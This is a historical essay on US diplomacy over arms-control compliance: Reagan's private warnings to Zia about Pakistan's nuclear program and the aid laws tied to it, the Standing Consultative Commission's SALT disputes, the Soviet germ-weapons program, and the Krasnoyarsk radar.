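On 26 November Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances." He offered options ranging from cutting off aid to issuing another warning. On 7 December Reagan met Zia at the White House and told him that Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel outside those safeguards. These limits did not cover uranium enrichment, the reason for the 1979 aid cutoff.

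By 1984 the enrichment plant at Kahuta had become too important to ignore. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that U.S. officials agreed Zia should promise in writing not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, but disagreed about what to threaten if he exceeded that limit. Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, wanted Reagan to say explicitly that aid would end. He warned that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid even if Pakistan began to stockpile weapons.

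In his letter of 12 September, Reagan said that enrichment above 5 percent would have the "same significance" as the acts he had already ruled out and the same implications for the security relationship, but he did not mention a cutoff. Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb and would do nothing to "embarrass your Administration." His reply left out the 5 percent limit. Four months later the administration notified Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

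Zia's promise not to embarrass Reagan came to matter more than it first appeared, because a government that helps to hide a program becomes partly dependent on the state that runs it. Carnegie and Carson point out that the suspected state can then bargain by threatening to go public. The documents do not show Zia making such a threat, but he had little need to, since American officials knew that a test or an open declaration would expose their policy as well as his program. In the spring of 1987, Assistant Secretary of State Richard Murphy described the danger as Zia reaching a point where he would be "blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President."

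### Laws that penalized facts

Secrecy was also hard to maintain because arrests by customs officers lead to trials. In July 1984 customs officers in Houston caught Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani, trying to smuggle out krytrons, electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, his only punishment was deportation. The reporter Seymour Hersh wrote in the New York Times that the prosecutors had failed to grasp the importance of papers linking Vaid to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. State Department lawyers denied going easy on Vaid, and in notes from August 1984 they called for "vigorous enforcement." But Arch Turrentine, an ACDA official, found Hersh's article generally accurate and thought that some people at the State Department might have held back for fear of upsetting Pakistan.

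Congress reacted to such reports by tying aid to further facts. Three laws then applied to Pakistan:

| Law | What ends the aid | How aid could continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment, 1976 | A state outside the NPT begins enriching uranium for weapons | Congress passes a waiver | Cutoff in 1979, waiver from 1981, brief lapse in 1987, then a shorter waiver |
| Solarz amendment, 1985 | A recipient or its agents illegally seek American goods for a nuclear explosive | The president waives it on security grounds | Reagan invoked and waived it in January 1988 |
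| Pressler amendment, 1985 | The president cannot certify each year that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid reduces the risk of its getting one | The president certifies | Certifications until 1989, cutoff in October 1990 |

Senator John Glenn had wanted a stricter law, requiring the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a weapon. After the Walters mission, no informed official could honestly have said that it was not developing one. The White House and its supporters instead got Congress to adopt the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan even if its program stopped just short of a finished device. A July 1986 briefing book said that Kahuta, at full capacity, could produce enough material for several devices a year, but that Pakistan did not possess one. Reagan certified in the fall that Pakistan had no device. He may have been correct.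 The Defense Intelligence Agency had a source who claimed that Pakistan had produced a weapon in October 1985, but it was still trying to confirm the report.

The law also gave officials a reason not to learn too much. Suppose a president thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Pakistan has a device, and can certify as long as he thinks it probably has none. If he certifies at once, aid continues. If he first insists on an inspection that would settle the matter, there is a 40 percent chance that aid will end. An official who would end aid to a nuclear-armed Pakistan should want the inspection, but one who wants aid to continue regardless can only lose by it. The Wilson Center papers fit this logic, and Burr concludes from them that officials feared hearing the "truth" from the Pakistanis because it would have made certification impossible.

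Intelligence agencies still collected evidence, and some officials pressed for ways to verify the 5 percent limit. But senior officials had reason to avoid an admission or an inspection result that left no room for doubt. In May 1986 Representative Stephen Solarz, sponsor of the Solarz Amendment, asked for independent verification during a visit to Pakistan. His hosts refused, calling it an intrusion on their sovereignty, and the aid continued. Congress could have reversed the incentive to avoid finding out by making aid depend on the president certifying that inspectors had checked, although Pakistan would then have lost aid for refusing inspections even if it had no device.

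In June 1986 Adelman reported to the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium well above 5 percent and could produce material for one or more nuclear devices. He wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" and, unless Washington applied real pressure, would conclude that he could "lie to us with impunity." Iklé's problem arose here in private, as each unpunished breach gave Zia more reason to expect that the next would also go unpunished. Adelman proposed making Zia choose between U.S. aid and the enrichment program. The State Department preferred to warn visiting Pakistani leaders that certification was becoming "very problematic."

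### The Pervez case

In July 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, another Pakistani, who had tried to buy beryllium and a special steel for centrifuges and had offered to bribe an official for an export license. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the debate that began within days. An ACDA lawyer found a good case for applying the Solarz amendment. The State Department wanted more evidence, and its lawyers wanted the president to be free to wait for the trial. Solarz answered that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence.

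The department prepared different accounts of the purchase for Congress and for foreign governments. Its talking points for Congress avoided assuming that Pakistan was behind the purchase and warned that a hasty reaction would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow about Afghanistan. At about the same time, it drafted a telegram for foreign governments that described the steel as "probably intended" for Pakistan's centrifuges. The telegram was meant to help other countries block exports, whereas a similar statement to Congress could have helped end the aid.

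In August Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state, told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent. Zia laughed at the charge and said that Washington would "have to accept my word." On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. The same day, Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Later that month the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding." On 15 January 1988 the White House invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it.

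Representative James Leach had predicted this. He thought the amendment put the administration so much "on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable, and he suggested smaller penalties, such as a partial cut in aid. Smaller penalties might have been more credible, because a suspected state can expect to escape punishment when the only penalty available would also sacrifice a more important goal.

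Some journalists make a more serious allegation about the case, that State Department officials had warned Pakistan before Inam ul-Haq, who was working with Pervez, slipped out of the United States just before he could be arrested. Adrian Levy, a journalist quoted in Mother Jones (2007), says that officials disrupted operations against the whole weapons program. The documents do not confirm these allegations. Armacost told Zia that his department had tried and failed to learn about the customs investigation, but had alerted Pakistan that "there was an issue here" that needed urgent attention. That alert could have been a tip-off or a general appeal to stop illegal purchases.

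The certifications continued through 1989, when the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not issue a certification, and the United States stopped military aid and most economic aid.

### Why Washington kept quiet

By then few interested governments can have thought that Pakistan's program was peaceful. The Wall Street Journal had reported on Reagan's letter to Zia within weeks, and early in 1987 Zia said that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. The administration withheld official confirmation and supporting details, but it shared some of its intelligence selectively by asking suppliers, including West Germany and Turkey, to block particular exports.

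Pakistan's program is hard to classify. Carnegie and Carson list it as hidden and South Korea's as publicized, yet the United States quietly consulted suppliers about both. The main difference was that it backed its demands on South Korea with specific threats, while it gave Pakistan warnings and more weapons.

The National Security Archive argues that the Afghan war took priority over stopping the bomb. The timing supports this explanation, since interest in penalties fell sharply after the Soviet invasion and the cutoff came after the Soviet withdrawal. In November 1988, MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* predicted that the next administration would look much more closely at the nuclear program as the war wound down. Opponents of penalties also repeatedly cite Afghanistan in the internal papers. But two facts complicate this account. Officials had begun to retreat in June 1979, six months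 before the invasion, and by 1990 Pakistan's program had advanced, so a certification would have been harder to defend even if the war had continued.

Several of the documents also support Carnegie and Carson's explanation, the fear of reactive violations. The 1979 cable warned that American nonproliferation policy would "collapse under the weight of two additional nuclear-weapons states." In 1981, State Department analysts expected India to answer a Pakistani test with tests of its own, and Shultz's 1982 memorandum mentioned the danger of a South Asian arms race.

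However, officials mostly feared the effect of a Pakistani test. That is a reason to stop Pakistan from testing, but a weaker reason to hide intelligence from India, which already suspected the worst. By 1984, according to a CIA memorandum that Burr published, Indian leaders believed Pakistan had enough material for a bomb, and an Indian strike on its facilities was a "near-term possibility." American analysts disagreed about how likely such an attack was. An official accusation might still have added to the pressure on India's leaders to act, which is probably the strongest security argument for keeping quiet. Carnegie and Carson's game leaves out this kind of reaction.

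The remaining explanation is that Washington had little leverage. The 1979 aid cutoff had not stopped the program, and in 1985 the CIA thought that another would lead Zia to speed up his weapons work and reduce his support for the Afghan resistance, and might even bring him down. But the earlier failure is a poor guide to what a later threat could have done, because Pakistan had more aid to lose after 1981. That year's package was worth eight times the $400 million that Carter had offered after the invasion, which Pakistan's leaders had dismissed as "peanuts." State Department analysts wrote in 1984 that Washington had more leverage over Pakistan than over India because Pakistan depended on American weapons. Adelman believed that Zia might give way if he had to choose between American aid and the weapons program. Reagan never forced that choice, so the belief that pressure would fail was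 never tested.

The Afghan war best explains why Washington imposed no penalty, and the fear of an arms race explains why it cared so much about a test. Neither fully explains why it said so little to its own public, since Indian and Soviet leaders could draw their own conclusions. The aid laws explain this most convincingly, because an official finding could have ended the aid on which the administration's Afghan policy depended.

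### Tolerance or a bargain

*Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that the United States tried to prevent Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, and disputes the idea that Washington simply made exceptions for its friends. When prevention failed, the United States made deals to keep them from testing or declaring their weapons, turning devices into usable arms, or passing nuclear material to others.

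On this view, Reagan's limits of 1982 were the terms of a reduced but still serious policy. The "no-test/no-transfer" idea of 1979 is good evidence for this view because it predates the Afghan war. The White House statement of January 1988 is also good evidence, since it said that Pakistan continued to honor "crucial nonproliferation criteria." But by then Armacost had told Zia that Pakistan was breaking the enrichment limit. If Pakistan could ignore that limit and still receive the benefits of the bargain, the policy is hard to distinguish from tolerance, at least on enrichment.

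The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) raise similar doubts. Hal Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how constant American opposition was, and he cites Brown's words about setting the issue aside. Leopoldo Nuti argues that strategic needs prevailed whenever the two goals clashed, and Julia Macdonald thinks the article has not overturned the view that Washington was gentler with valuable allies. These objections are compatible with a narrower version of the argument. Washington gave up on stopping enrichment but kept trying to prevent a test, and Pakistan did not test.

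### What the silence bought and what it cost

The clearest benefit was that aid continued to reach Pakistan and, through it, the Afghan resistance. The CIA expected a cutoff to weaken Zia's support for the resistance, and Australian and British diplomats suggested in 1986 that Pakistan might then seek an accommodation over Afghanistan. But Zia had his own reasons to oppose a Soviet army on his border, so he might have kept supporting the resistance with less help. It is also uncertain how much the aid contributed to the Soviet decision to leave.

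Silence probably made the aid safer, but it may not have been essential. In 1981 Congress openly waived the Symington amendment for a country it knew to be enriching uranium, and it passed another waiver after the Pervez arrest. By waiving the Solarz amendment, Reagan in effect admitted publicly that Pakistan had broken American law and would receive aid anyway. The administration might therefore have been able to state the facts and ask Congress to put the war first. But Adelman, who wanted more pressure, wrote in 1984 that Congress would "move overwhelmingly to end aid" if Pakistan began stockpiling weapons.

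Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, just after India tested its own. The threat of losing American aid may have helped prevent a test in the 1980s. But Congress had made this threat publicly, in the 1981 law, and it cannot explain why Pakistan waited another eight years after most of the aid ended. Pakistan may also have felt little need to test. In 1985 Energy Department experts apparently believed Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapons without a full nuclear test. According to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology of Khan's career, he acquired blueprints in the early 1980s of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. At most, silence helped by letting Zia go on denying the program. An open accusation might have made him defend it in public, or shown him that he had less to lose by testing.

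The greatest harm to weigh against the benefits of silence is the Pakistani arsenal itself, but only a little of it can be blamed on silence. Pakistan decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, and the US aid cutoffs of 1979 and 1990 did not make it stop. Washington may have missed a chance between 1982 and 1986, when it had a great deal of aid to withhold and Pakistan had not yet produced much weapons-grade uranium. A private ultimatum could have tested that chance, so the lack of a penalty mattered more than the lack of publicity.

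Khan built his network to buy parts for Pakistan, and it later became the basis for selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. CIA analysts speculated in 1979 that Pakistan might share its technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq, and Shultz warned Reagan in 1982 about transfers to "unstable Arab countries." Washington made it easier for the network to survive by sparing the government that protected it, and Turrentine thought that Washington's handling of the Vaid case had signaled that it was "rather relaxed" about Pakistan's program. Still, the documents do not show that officials in the 1980s knew of the sales and hid them. A public campaign might have stopped some suppliers from selling to Khan, but private requests to those suppliers were already partly achieving this.

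Congress's loss of trust can be attributed more directly to the policy. Lawmakers passed the Solarz amendment after the Vaid case, and after the Pervez arrest they let the Symington waiver lapse, which temporarily halted new aid commitments. They then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, the acting director of ACDA, warned that without "meaningful nuclear restraint" the United States would probably be unable to sustain a significant relationship with Pakistan after the Afghan war. His warning proved correct in 1990, when Washington cut off aid. By the time it imposed this penalty, which it had threatened in private for eight years, Pakistan could already enrich uranium to weapons grade, and the United States had given up its main source of influence over Pakistan's later decisions.

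## Raising it privately: Soviet compliance disputes before and after the Cold War's worst years

Reagan's private warnings did not stop Pakistan's nuclear program, but his administration never imposed the penalty it threatened. Private complaints worked better in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union raised suspected violations of the first strategic arms agreements in a confidential commission. Several of the disputed activities ended soon afterwards, usually without an admission of fault. Private complaints achieved much less in 1990 against the secret Soviet biological weapons program.

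### Why a private threat can work

After a private complaint, a leader can halt a weapons program without seeming to confess or give in, either by offering no explanation or by saying the work was finished anyway.

The usual theory of threats nevertheless favors publicity. A leader who threatens openly and then does nothing loses standing at home, and this risk, called an audience cost, makes the threat believable. A leader can drop a private threat without that loss. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, changed the model by giving both leaders a domestic audience. He found that a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be equally effective, because the threatened leader can give way without losing standing at home.

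A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the suspected state would lose 4 points by giving up a program and 10 if the threatened penalty were imposed, and its leader would lose another 5 by backing down in public. If the threat is public and the penalty certain, the state loses 9 by giving way and 10 by continuing, so it gives way. If the threat is private and the state sees only a 50 percent chance of the penalty, it loses 4 by giving way and an average of 5 by continuing, so it again gives way. If the leader would lose 7 points instead of 5 by retreating in public, the public threat would fail but the private one would still work.

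The private threat stops working once the suspected state puts the chance of a penalty below 40 percent, and it has good reason to doubt the threat, since private threats are easy to make and abandon. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) counters that a threat over one issue can damage the whole relationship, so governments have a reason not to make threats they don't mean. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) also cites Anne Sartori's argument that governments avoid bluffing because they want others to believe them next time. Both arguments apply better to a first warning than to a fifth. By 1986, after four years of empty warnings, Zia could reasonably put the chance of a penalty well below 40 percent.

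### The Standing Consultative Commission

According to a White House paper in the Ford Library, American negotiators proposed a forum for disputes about compliance in the second week of the SALT talks in 1969. The American and Soviet governments created this forum, the Standing Consultative Commission, under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, both signed in May 1972. The commission first met in Geneva a year later.

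Much of what outsiders know about the Standing Consultative Commission's work comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy and chose its own advisers. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, had spent 14 years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space programs. His Soviet counterpart, G. I. Ustinov, was a general. The two sides met at least twice a year and took turns presiding, and either could call an extra session.

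The commission's rules required private proceedings, which neither side could publish without the other's consent. The press learned only the dates when sessions opened and closed and the location of each meeting. The CIA did not release a 386-page file of minutes, *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), until almost thirty years later. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, however, that the Americans had made clear while negotiating the rule that a commissioner could not veto a decision by Washington to publish. The administration also informed committees in both houses of Congress of any understandings the commission reached.

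When American intelligence agencies found something questionable, a working group from several departments studied it and made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise it. If he decided to, the American commissioner put the matter to his Soviet counterpart under instructions from Washington, and a senior intelligence officer on the delegation advised him on protecting sources. The two sides usually told each other in advance what they would discuss, and could exchange messages between sessions. The commissioners held the most sensitive discussions in a very small group, but still passed each other formal statements there. Soviet complaints reached Washington by cable the same day.

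Commissioners could speak more bluntly in this setting than their governments could in public. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, said that the word "cheating" came up in the meetings and that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in confidence. They resented Americans "going around the world calling them liars and cheats." The low rank of the participants may also have helped. Min and Katagiri, who study signals between governments, argue that when talks begin at a higher level, they are likely to be less private and the participants posture more.

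### Eight American complaints

The State Department described the outcome of each dispute in a July 1979 report, which the committee printed with the hearing. The United States had raised eight issues:

| What the United States questioned | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|
| New silos that might hold extra missiles | The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence agreed |
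| Growing concealment of weapons programs | By early 1975 it no longer seemed to be growing |
| The SS-19, much larger than the missile it replaced | The Soviets kept it, and the SALT II negotiators took over the question |
| An air-defense radar that tracked ballistic missiles | The tracking stopped |
| A false report that the Soviets had fully dismantled surplus test launchers | The United States asked for accurate reports in future |
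| A missile-defense radar at a site in Kamchatka | The Soviets kept it, and both sides agreed that the site was a test range |
| Late dismantling of 41 old missile launchers | The Soviets admitted the delay and set a new date |
| A large net over a missile silo | The Soviets removed it but denied that the rules applied |

Buchheim gave the committee the same assurance the State Department had given in 1978, that the Soviets had stopped every disputed activity or new information had explained it. By a stricter count, that was true of five of the eight disputes. The Soviets stopped the radar tracking, removed the net, stopped expanding their concealment and went ahead with the late dismantling, and the silos had an innocent explanation. In the other three cases, the United States accepted what the Soviets had already done, though it recorded its objection to the false report. The administration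 was seeking the Senate's approval of SALT II, so it had a reason to describe the record favorably.

The late dismantling is the only case in which Moscow openly admitted a fault, and it did so before the Americans raised the matter. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer, thought the admission had been difficult for the Soviets and must have needed approval from their highest leaders. Graybeal called the delay the only clear violation he knew of, although it broke a timetable agreed in the commission, not a limit in the treaties. The State Department said the Soviets met their new deadline of 1 June 1976, but the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that American intelligence found the work was not finished until October.

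The Soviet Union raised six issues of its own, and Graybeal thought only one was a real concern. From 1973, American crews put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. Moscow called this deliberate concealment. Washington replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. It maintained throughout that it had never broken the agreement. The United States behaved much as the Soviets did over the net, which suggests that backing down without admitting a violation was useful to democracies too.

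The Soviets seem to have raised some of their other complaints to balance the American ones. Compliance took up little of the commission's time, but Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on dividing that time about equally between the two sides. For instance, they asked about 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles, some of which the US government had already sold. A state that complains in private should therefore expect complaints in return and have its answers ready.

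### The radar that stopped tracking

Graybeal ranked the air-defense radar case as the most important of the eight. The ABM Treaty restricted defenses against long-range ballistic missiles but not defenses against aircraft. NTI's *ABM Treaty* explains that, to keep either side from turning air defenses into missile defenses, the treaty barred the parties from giving other radars and missiles the ability to counter ballistic missiles and from testing them "in an ABM mode."

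In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down over a test range. The Soviets might have been preparing the SA-5 for missile defense, which the treaty forbade, or using the radar to measure their own missile tests, which it allowed. The State Department judged that upgrading the SA-5 for missile defense would have required much more testing and large, visible changes to the rest of the system. It saw no such changes, so the United States had time to ask the Soviets about the radar.

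The United States called a special session of the commission, which ran from 28 January to 13 February 1975, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). Secrecy almost failed beforehand, when American publications ran articles about the supposed violations to be discussed, and Moscow complained about the leaks. The Soviets answered that they had not tested any air-defense radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for measurement or safety at test ranges. The tracking stopped soon afterward.

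The Soviets may have stopped because of the complaint, or because they already had the data they wanted. The timing makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. Either way, the United States got the result it wanted without establishing which purpose the radar had served. Graybeal also cited the case as proof that the commission could settle a sensitive issue without exposing intelligence sources.

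The two sides then clarified the rule with an agreed statement on the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode," which the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces. In a related statement, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the American commissioner said that a radar did not break the rule merely because missiles passed through its field of view, and that any future doubts would go back to the commission. Such definitions prevent innocent disputes, but Graybeal had warned the senators that a precise limit encourages the other side to design around it, whereas vague wording leaves more room to challenge suspicious activity.

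### Did the commission excuse violations?

Critics thought this method of settling disputes let Moscow rewrite the agreements. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* reports that former Defense Secretary Melvin Laird accused the Soviets of cheating, while the State Department's 1978 compliance report found that they had exploited loopholes but committed no clear-cut violation. By 1985 such critics held office. Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, whereas "the problem is violations." He argued, with support from Reagan's arms adviser Paul Nitze, that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had done.

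The SS-19 fits this description best. In 1972 the United States wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what counted as heavy. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets first tested the much larger SS-19 in April 1973. The United States did not complain until early 1975, partly because estimating the missile's volume took time and partly because officials disagreed about how to raise the issue. SALT II later set the upper limit for new light missiles at the size of the SS-19, a size the Americans had hoped to rule out.

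But Moscow had gone against only an American statement, and Graybeal told the senators that such statements did not bind the Soviets. The negotiators had failed to get Moscow to agree to the limit in 1972, and the commission had no power to add it afterwards. The Kamchatka radar was also a doubtful case, because an older radar already stood there when the two sides signed the treaty.

Perle's objection is more convincing as a warning about incentives. If complaints usually end in an agreed clarification, each side gains by acting first and explaining later. A commission can reduce that advantage only by raising questions before the other side has deployed the new weapon. It also has no remedy when one side refuses to change course, as the Soviet Union later did over the Siberian radar. But the Reagan administration gave the commission little chance to work. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*,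 finds that Washington heavily downplayed it between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of cheating made useful talks there harder.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, had neither inspectors nor a standing commission. The Soviet Union violated it by building a vast program to develop germ weapons behind a civilian cover organization called Biopreparat. Western governments had been suspicious since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Moscow blamed on tainted meat. In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major institutes, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

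In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) uses Kremlin documents to reconstruct what followed. Britain shared Pasechnik's account with the United States, but President George H. W. Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December. Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal and began to prepare. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal within a day.

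On 14 May the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the program. Hoffman calls the memorandum highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, and even to Gorbachev, as well as to the outside world. Two days later Secretary of State James Baker handed a short paper to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in the back of a limousine with only two interpreters present. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so but would check. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and in July Baker supplied a second paper.

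Officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the reply. On 1 August Shevardnadze was to tell Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying is "always unproductive." After long negotiations, British and American experts visited Soviet sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

Russia's position changed only after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that biological weapons work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and in the spring of 1992 he ordered an end to the program. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia said it had stopped offensive work and agreed to visits to civilian biological sites. Visits to military sites were to follow on a reciprocal basis. Western teams saw some civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three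 governments never agreed on terms for the military laboratories, and the visits lapsed. As early as January 1993, The Spectator (1993) reported signs that officials were disobeying Yeltsin's order.

### Why London and Washington stayed quiet

Moscow knew that Pasechnik had left and roughly what he could reveal, so protecting the source can't have been the main reason for the secrecy. It still left the Soviets unsure how much he had said, and may have given him some personal protection. The Spectator article said that the British press had never named him before.

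The stronger reason for keeping the protest private was probably Gorbachev's weak position. In May 1990 the two governments were negotiating arms control and a united Germany's membership of NATO. The National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) recounts that Baker found Gorbachev under severe pressure that month, and quotes the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, describing him as "an embattled leader." Three days before he delivered the protest, Matlock sent Washington a cable titled "Gorbachev Confronts Crisis of Power," also published by the National Security Archive. A public charge of building germ weapons would have humiliated the leader on whom all these negotiations depended. It would also have given American opponents of new arms treaties a powerful argument.

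Secrecy helped protect those negotiations and may have made the first visits easier to arrange, but it did not end the program. Kurizaki's model suggests one reason. Privacy spares a leader public embarrassment, but Gorbachev's main difficulty was with his own military and its allies in the party, who knew about the complaint. For them, any retreat meant dismantling a program they had spent years building and denying. Hoffman also mentions no penalty that Baker or Bush attached to continued denial. Moscow could refuse without any obvious loss as long as the two governments valued Gorbachev's survival more than a quick end to the program.

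It is harder to say whether publicity would have worked better. An open accusation might have strengthened the officials who wanted more candor, or it might have united the leadership behind Yazov. Yeltsin could admit the violation partly because he could blame the previous regime for it. This fits Roberts's finding that states have seldom returned to compliance without a change of regime. The long private exchange had at least prepared London and Washington to ask for access when the regime changed.

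### When to stop talking privately

The disputes of the 1970s had features that the biological weapons case lacked. The Soviets could stop tracking missiles or remove a net while giving up almost nothing, and the United States could see for itself that they had. The text was unclear enough for each side to claim innocence, and both governments wanted SALT II. Ending the germ program meant shutting down a network that employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001). Satellites could not show what happened inside its laboratories, and work on offensive weapons had no innocent explanation.

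Repeated denial is weak evidence that raising an issue privately has failed. The Soviets changed their behavior over the SA-5 radar and the net while denying any fault, and an innocent government would deny the charge too. If guilty governments deny in 95 percent of cases and innocent ones in all of them, the accuser learns almost nothing from a denial. Denial is more worrying when, as in August 1990, it contradicts detailed inside evidence and the government offers nothing that others can check.

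Requests for evidence are also ambiguous, because an innocent government needs to know the charge before it can answer and a guilty one wants to know what to hide. Graybeal warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out how American intelligence worked or how much it had missed. The complaining government can usually name the place, the activity and the change it wants without saying how it knows. If the suspected state keeps asking about the source and ignores offers to settle the matter by a visit or an exchange of data, it is probably trying to find out how the information got out.

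Continued work at the site is the clearest sign that private talks have failed, if the complaining government can see that work. If it can't, as with the Soviet laboratories, it should judge the talks by the access it gets, and visits that exclude the most suspicious buildings are a poor substitute for compliance.

A government should set a deadline for private talks when the suspected program is approaching a point after which it would be much harder to reverse. If a forbidden facility will be ready in 24 months, and organizing a public response strong enough to stop it would take 10 months, private talks should end by month 14. If the facility could be ready six months sooner than expected, they should end by month 8. Talks about the SA-5 radar did not need a deadline, because an upgrade was still far off and the next missile tests would show whether the Soviets had stopped.

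The germ program was already running, so it had no such point ahead of it, and any deadline would have had to be for access. After the flat denial of August 1990, Bush and Thatcher could reasonably have asked for unrestricted visits by a stated date. That request would have carried weight only if they had first decided how to respond if Moscow refused, and were willing to risk their dealings with Gorbachev by doing so.

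## Going public: the Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1984 the United States began publicly denouncing a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, as a violation. The Soviet Union admitted the violation before Britain and the United States protested about its germ program in 1990. Several of the same Soviet officials handled both disputes under Gorbachev, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of publicity from what he might have done anyway.

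### A radar facing the wrong way

The ABM Treaty was meant to keep each side from defending its whole territory against the other's missiles. A government can stockpile interceptors in secret, but a large radar takes years to build and is visible in satellite photographs during construction. The negotiators therefore restricted radars to give each side years of warning if the other began to prepare a nationwide defense. Article VI, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (August 1983), allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only along the edge of the national territory and "oriented outward." A radar deep inside the country might also do "battle management," tracking individual warheads and directing interceptors to them.

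The Krasnoyarsk radar was a phased array, which steers its beam electronically from a fixed face. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report based on satellite photographs by the US National Photographic Interpretation Center, placed it about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, facing northeast across eastern Siberia. An early-warning radar there would have broken both halves of the rule. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking satellites and spacecraft, a use the treaty allowed anywhere.

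One reason to doubt this was the angle at which the antennas leaned back:

| Soviet radars | Tilt of the antenna faces | Use, in the analysts' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 20° | Early warning |
| Pechora, Lyaki and Sary-Shagan | 20° | Early warning |
| Older satellite-tracking radars | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together | Tracking satellites |
| Two radars near Moscow | 25° | Battle management |
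| Pushkino, north of Moscow | 30° | Guiding interceptors |

Older Soviet early-warning radars had faces tilted at 20 degrees and covered the sky from the horizon up to about 65 degrees, which suits detecting warheads as they come over the horizon. Satellites can pass directly overhead, so the radars built to track them combined faces at several angles.

General Richard Ellis, by then the American member of the Standing Consultative Commission, raised further objections there in 1983. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reported them from a leaked secret document. Ellis said the radar closely resembled others that Moscow had identified as early-warning radars and filled an obvious gap in their coverage. He also said it was in the wrong place to observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, which was part of its stated purpose.

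The tilt also counted against the more alarming American theory, that the radar was meant for battle management, because the battle-management radars near Moscow leaned back further. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), CIA officials said the radar could give early warning but that its data could also "feed an ABM system," while the Defense Department stressed that it could be part of a nationwide defense. Both uses were illegal at this site, so Washington only had to rule out space tracking to prove a violation.

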